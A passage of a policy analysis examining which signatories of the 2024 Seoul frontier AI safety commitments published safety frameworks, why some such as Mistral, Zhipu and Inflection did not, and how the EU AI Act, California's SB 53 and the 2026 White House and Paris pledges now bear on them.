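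There is still no sign of a framework from Zhipu, though it can no longer easily claim that its models fall outside the commitments or that it lacks the resources. One of its models rivals American ones at hacking, so it is hard to argue that a promise about frontier AI doesn't apply. The company is also no longer a start-up short of resources. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, records that Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, the first major Chinese AI developer to go public.

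### Inflection after Microsoft

In March 2024, two months before Inflection signed the commitments at the Seoul summit, Microsoft hired most of its employees, including Mustafa Suleyman, its co-founder and chief executive. The remaining company shifted from its consumer chatbot, Pi, to selling AI to businesses.

Inflection had lost most of the people who built its models and was no longer trying to keep up with the largest developers, so it might never own a frontier model again. A framework would have set out how it would handle models it did not have. It is therefore doubtful how much its promise about frontier models ever covered.

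But Inflection knew all this when it signed, so Microsoft's move can't be treated as a later event that made the promise impossible to keep. Reid Hoffman praised the commitments on the company's behalf after that move. Inflection had also made similar promises before, as one of seven companies that gave the White House voluntary safety commitments in July 2023. The sensible course would have been to publish a page or two saying that it had no frontier model, did not plan to train one, and would publish a full framework if that changed.

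It could have worked from an existing example. METR offers to help developers with their policies, and its example drafts include one called *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. METR stresses that the drafts are illustrations, not recommendations.

### The Technology Innovation Institute and its neighbour

The Technology Innovation Institute publishes its safety material with its Falcon models. The licence for recent versions includes an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. The model cards for earlier versions, short technical descriptions released with the models, warn that Falcon reproduces stereotypes and biases common online and advise anyone building a product to add guardrails.

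An acceptable use policy binds the people who download a model and depends on them to obey it. It doesn't address the Seoul promise, which was about the developer's own decisions, including the decision not to release a model at all. Since the Technology Innovation Institute had committed to open-sourcing its language models, the conditions for release were the most useful thing it could have written down.

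The institute could also have argued that the promise hardly applied to it. Two months before the deadline, it released Falcon 3, a family of models with no more than 10 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of the day. Like Inflection, it could have said so in a short framework.

G42, based in the same city as the Technology Innovation Institute, published its framework four days before the deadline. In *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025), described SaferAI as a co-author of that framework. This help may have improved the framework, but the institute still compares poorly with G42 because it had the same national government, the same nine months and its own research staff.

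## Why the commitments reached some companies and not others

All seven large American signatories had a safety framework on METR's December 2025 list, but only three of the other nine did (Naver, G42 and Cohere). None of the remaining six appears to have published one since. The six are IBM and Inflection, the only American companies among the nine, and four of the seven companies from other countries.

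Although the numbers are small, chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the seven large American developers and the other nine companies. If ten frameworks were distributed at random among the sixteen companies, all seven large American developers would receive one about 1% of the time. The split within the nine is much weaker evidence. If three frameworks were distributed at random among them, the two American companies, IBM and Inflection, would both miss out about 40% of the time, so their lack of frameworks is not enough to conclude that smaller American signatories are less reliable than foreign ones.

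The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR had already counted twelve in March, so the growth came in the weeks around the Paris deadline and then stopped.

### Four possible reasons

A company that doesn't build frontier models has little to put in a framework. This could account for Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, and it fits the large American developers, which build frontier models and have published frameworks. It doesn't explain why three of the other companies published. Naver did so even though its language model is below the frontier by the company's own terms, and Cohere could have made the same case for its models. Nor does it explain Zhipu, which had a model in 2026 that rivalled American ones at hacking but still had no framework.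 The six companies that didn't publish also don't appear to have told the public that the promise didn't apply to them, as they naturally would have if this was their reason.

A shortage of staff explains even less. IBM and Samsung could each have assigned a team to write a framework, but IBM summarised its existing governance and Samsung wrote about AI on consumer devices. Magic, a start-up, published what it called an AGI Readiness Policy, and Cohere is far smaller than IBM. Help was also available, and G42 used it. Only Inflection may have had too few people to write a full framework, after Microsoft hired most of its employees.

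Peer pressure fits the gap between the two groups better. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The forum publishes technical reports on implementing safety frameworks. All six members had a framework by March 2025, and a member without one would have looked odd to the others. None of the nine belonged to the forum at the end of 2024. Membership was not necessary for publishing a framework, since xAI published one without belonging to the forum.

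Governments applied little pressure. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, the Paris summit's programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in time for it. Companies without a framework therefore did not have to explain its absence publicly at the summit.

Among the nine companies, though, pressure is a poor predictor of which ones published a framework. The Midas Project's press release singled out only Mistral, which later came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, but Mistral has not published a framework. Naver published its framework in June 2024, before anyone had started tracking compliance. The companies' customers don't explain the difference either. Cohere and IBM both sell to businesses that worry about data security, but only Cohere wrote a framework around that concern.

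The remaining possible explanation is that a company's home country relies on other rules. All three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, lack a framework, as one would expect if Chinese companies look to their own government for instructions. But South Korea (Naver and Samsung), Abu Dhabi (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and the United States each have signatories both with and without a framework.

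Mistral does not seem to be a second case, although EU law now covers the same ground. It is hard to believe that Mistral skipped the voluntary promise because it preferred to wait for binding rules. The EU's code of practice came out in July 2025, five months after the Seoul deadline. That same summer, Mistral signed an open letter asking the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, as MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* reported.

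The large American developers probably wrote frameworks partly because they were at the frontier and partly because their peers were watching. The two causes can't be separated with this evidence, because mostly the same companies had both. Among the nine companies, rules in its home country may explain Zhipu's case. For the others, the deciding factor seems to have been whether the company's leaders wanted a framework. Naver wrote one within a month and G42 brought in outside experts, while Mistral's chief executive thought the risks were ill defined. This explanation is unsatisfying because what leaders wanted is easiest to see after the company has acted.

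### An earlier test at the White House

In 2023, before the Seoul commitments, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies. Apple joined them in July 2024. Nine of these sixteen companies, including Cohere, IBM and Inflection, also signed the Seoul commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats or reports the limitations of its models. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team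 settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The average across all 16 companies was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. IBM had the highest score outside the forum at 53.3%, while Cohere scored about 43% and Inflection 36.7%.

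IBM's scores help explain its conduct after Seoul. It scored 86% on public reporting, the same as Google and Amazon, so it had people who could document its AI work. But it scored zero on red-teaming and on the security of model weights, which are much closer to the subject of a safety framework. Inflection also scored zero on both. Cohere got a third of the points for red-teaming and none for weight security, though eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta, got none for weight security.

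Some low scores may still be too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or image models and had nothing to watermark. The four watermarking indicators supplied four of Inflection's eleven points. Scores can also be too low, because a company could have done the work without publishing anything about it, and only one of the eight commitments asked for public reports.

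Companies that signed in the first round, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, while those that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had over fifteen months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues doubted that extra time was the main reason for the gap. They suggested that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Inflection, a first-round signatory that had since lost its staff and changed its business, scored far below the rest of that group.

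The gap between forum members and other companies is nearly the same as in the Seoul count, although it comes from a different set of promises and a different scoring method. This makes the pattern more likely to be real. It doesn't show that the forum caused the gap, because the members are also among the largest developers, which have the most to lose from a reputation for carelessness.

### Which of the nine the law now covers

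Three laws now impose duties concerning severe risks from AI models, but only on developers of very large models. The laws measure size mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Law | Who must manage severe risks | What the law requires of them | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce the risks, and show the regulator how | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
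| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of systems at or above 10²⁶ operations | Assess and reduce the risks, and report to the science ministry | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

The EU's basic duties apply to many more companies than its duties on severe risk. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers outside Europe must comply if they offer their models there. These duties certainly cover Mistral, Cohere and IBM. They probably also cover the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, whose open models Europeans can download, though the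 Act exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

Of the nine companies, only Mistral, Cohere and IBM have signed the EU's code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Among the large American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The safety chapter requires a framework much like the one the companies promised in Seoul, but only from the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. Mistral is the most likely of the nine to be one of them, while Cohere and IBM can sign the code without having to produce a framework.

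A provider that is required to have a safety framework must give it to the EU's AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. Under the EU's code of practice, it has to publish a summary only where that would help assess or reduce the risks, so Mistral could comply without publishing its framework.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, levy fines and have a model taken off the market (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). For models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027 (Hill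 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

South Korea's law applies to Naver and Samsung, but mostly through provisions that don't concern severe risk. They must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and they have extra duties in high-impact areas such as health care. Naver built its 2026 framework around those extra duties. The duties on severe risk start at a scale of training that probably neither company has reached. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

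California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the closest of the three to the Seoul promise because it requires developers to publish safety frameworks. None of the nine companies is known to meet both its revenue and training-compute tests, so the law mainly binds companies that had already kept the promise. IBM and Samsung earn far more than the required $500 million a year but have not announced a model close to the training threshold, and Inflection is unlikely to meet either test.

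The Midas Project has used SB 53 in a way that it could not use the Seoul commitments. In September 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. Under a framework it had published in May to meet the law, OpenAI was to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers for the three major releases that followed, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed those models under an older framework, which The Midas Project pointed out does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied.

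The accusation is a different kind of claim from a letter grade, whether or not it holds up. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project told Forlini that companies can choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through". In 2025 Johnston could only give a company a low grade for a poor framework. Now a state attorney general can seek a penalty if a company doesn't follow its own framework, but nobody can bring that complaint against Inflection or Samsung.

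### The pledges of autumn 2026

Governments kept collecting voluntary promises even as these laws took effect. On 29 September 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to put internal controls on their models, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce the accord.

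None of the nine signed the pledge. The six companies that did had all signed the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia was a late addition, and all were on METR's list. The pledge was for companies already writing frameworks, and it has moved faster than the Seoul commitments did. In early December the six agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. The dates are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

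The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron hosted on 9 November, included a wider range of companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The list was still changing a day later, when Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had nine companies, without Sakana AI, and nine countries instead of six. Cohere and Mistral appear on both lists and are the only two of the nine to have signed either of the autumn pledges.

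Developers who signed in Paris promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting the models down. They also acknowledge the danger of people stripping the safeguards out of open models, a notable admission for Mistral. But the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA complained it was too weak.

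The declaration cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork for cooperation. Five of the ten companies had signed those commitments, and four of the five had since published a framework. The fifth, Mistral, had not published one 21 months after the deadline, so it endorsed a declaration that cites a commitment it had not kept. The declaration includes no request for Mistral to publish the overdue framework.

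### Is it worth signing everyone up?

The best argument for a wide pledge is that nobody knows which companies will matter later. In May 2024, few people outside China would have listed Zhipu, then a start-up, among dangerous developers. Two years later it was holding back a model because of its hacking ability. A pledge limited to the leading companies of 2024 would have left Zhipu out, but because it had signed, outsiders could fairly ask where its framework was.

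A public list of names with a date attached also makes checking easier. The Midas Project, which relies largely on volunteers, could launch its tracker on the day of the deadline because the UK government had published who had signed and what they had committed to do. A pledge can also serve as a draft for law. SB 53 requires much the same document as the Seoul text, and the White House accord includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It is uncertain how much of this resulted from Seoul, since some companies had been publishing frameworks since September 2023, eight months before the summit.

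A company gets credit on the day it signs and faces no penalty if it does nothing more. Wang and colleagues warned that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. IBM and Samsung both present documents with no risk thresholds as part of keeping their commitments. Even a published framework may not show whether a company has kept its word, because *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found many commitments too vague to verify.

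The problem is worse when a wide range of companies signs the same text. Wang and colleagues thought some of the White House commitments made little sense for some of the companies. They recommended tailoring commitments to each company's role and asking for a public report after, say, six months. For Seoul, that could have meant asking OpenAI or Google for a full framework and Inflection for a one-page statement.

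The objection about unearned credit is strong, but it applies more to how governments ran these pledges than to inviting many companies. The hosts in Paris could have given each signatory five minutes in February 2025 to present its framework or explain why it had none. In November 2026 they could have asked Mistral for the old document before accepting its signature on a new one.
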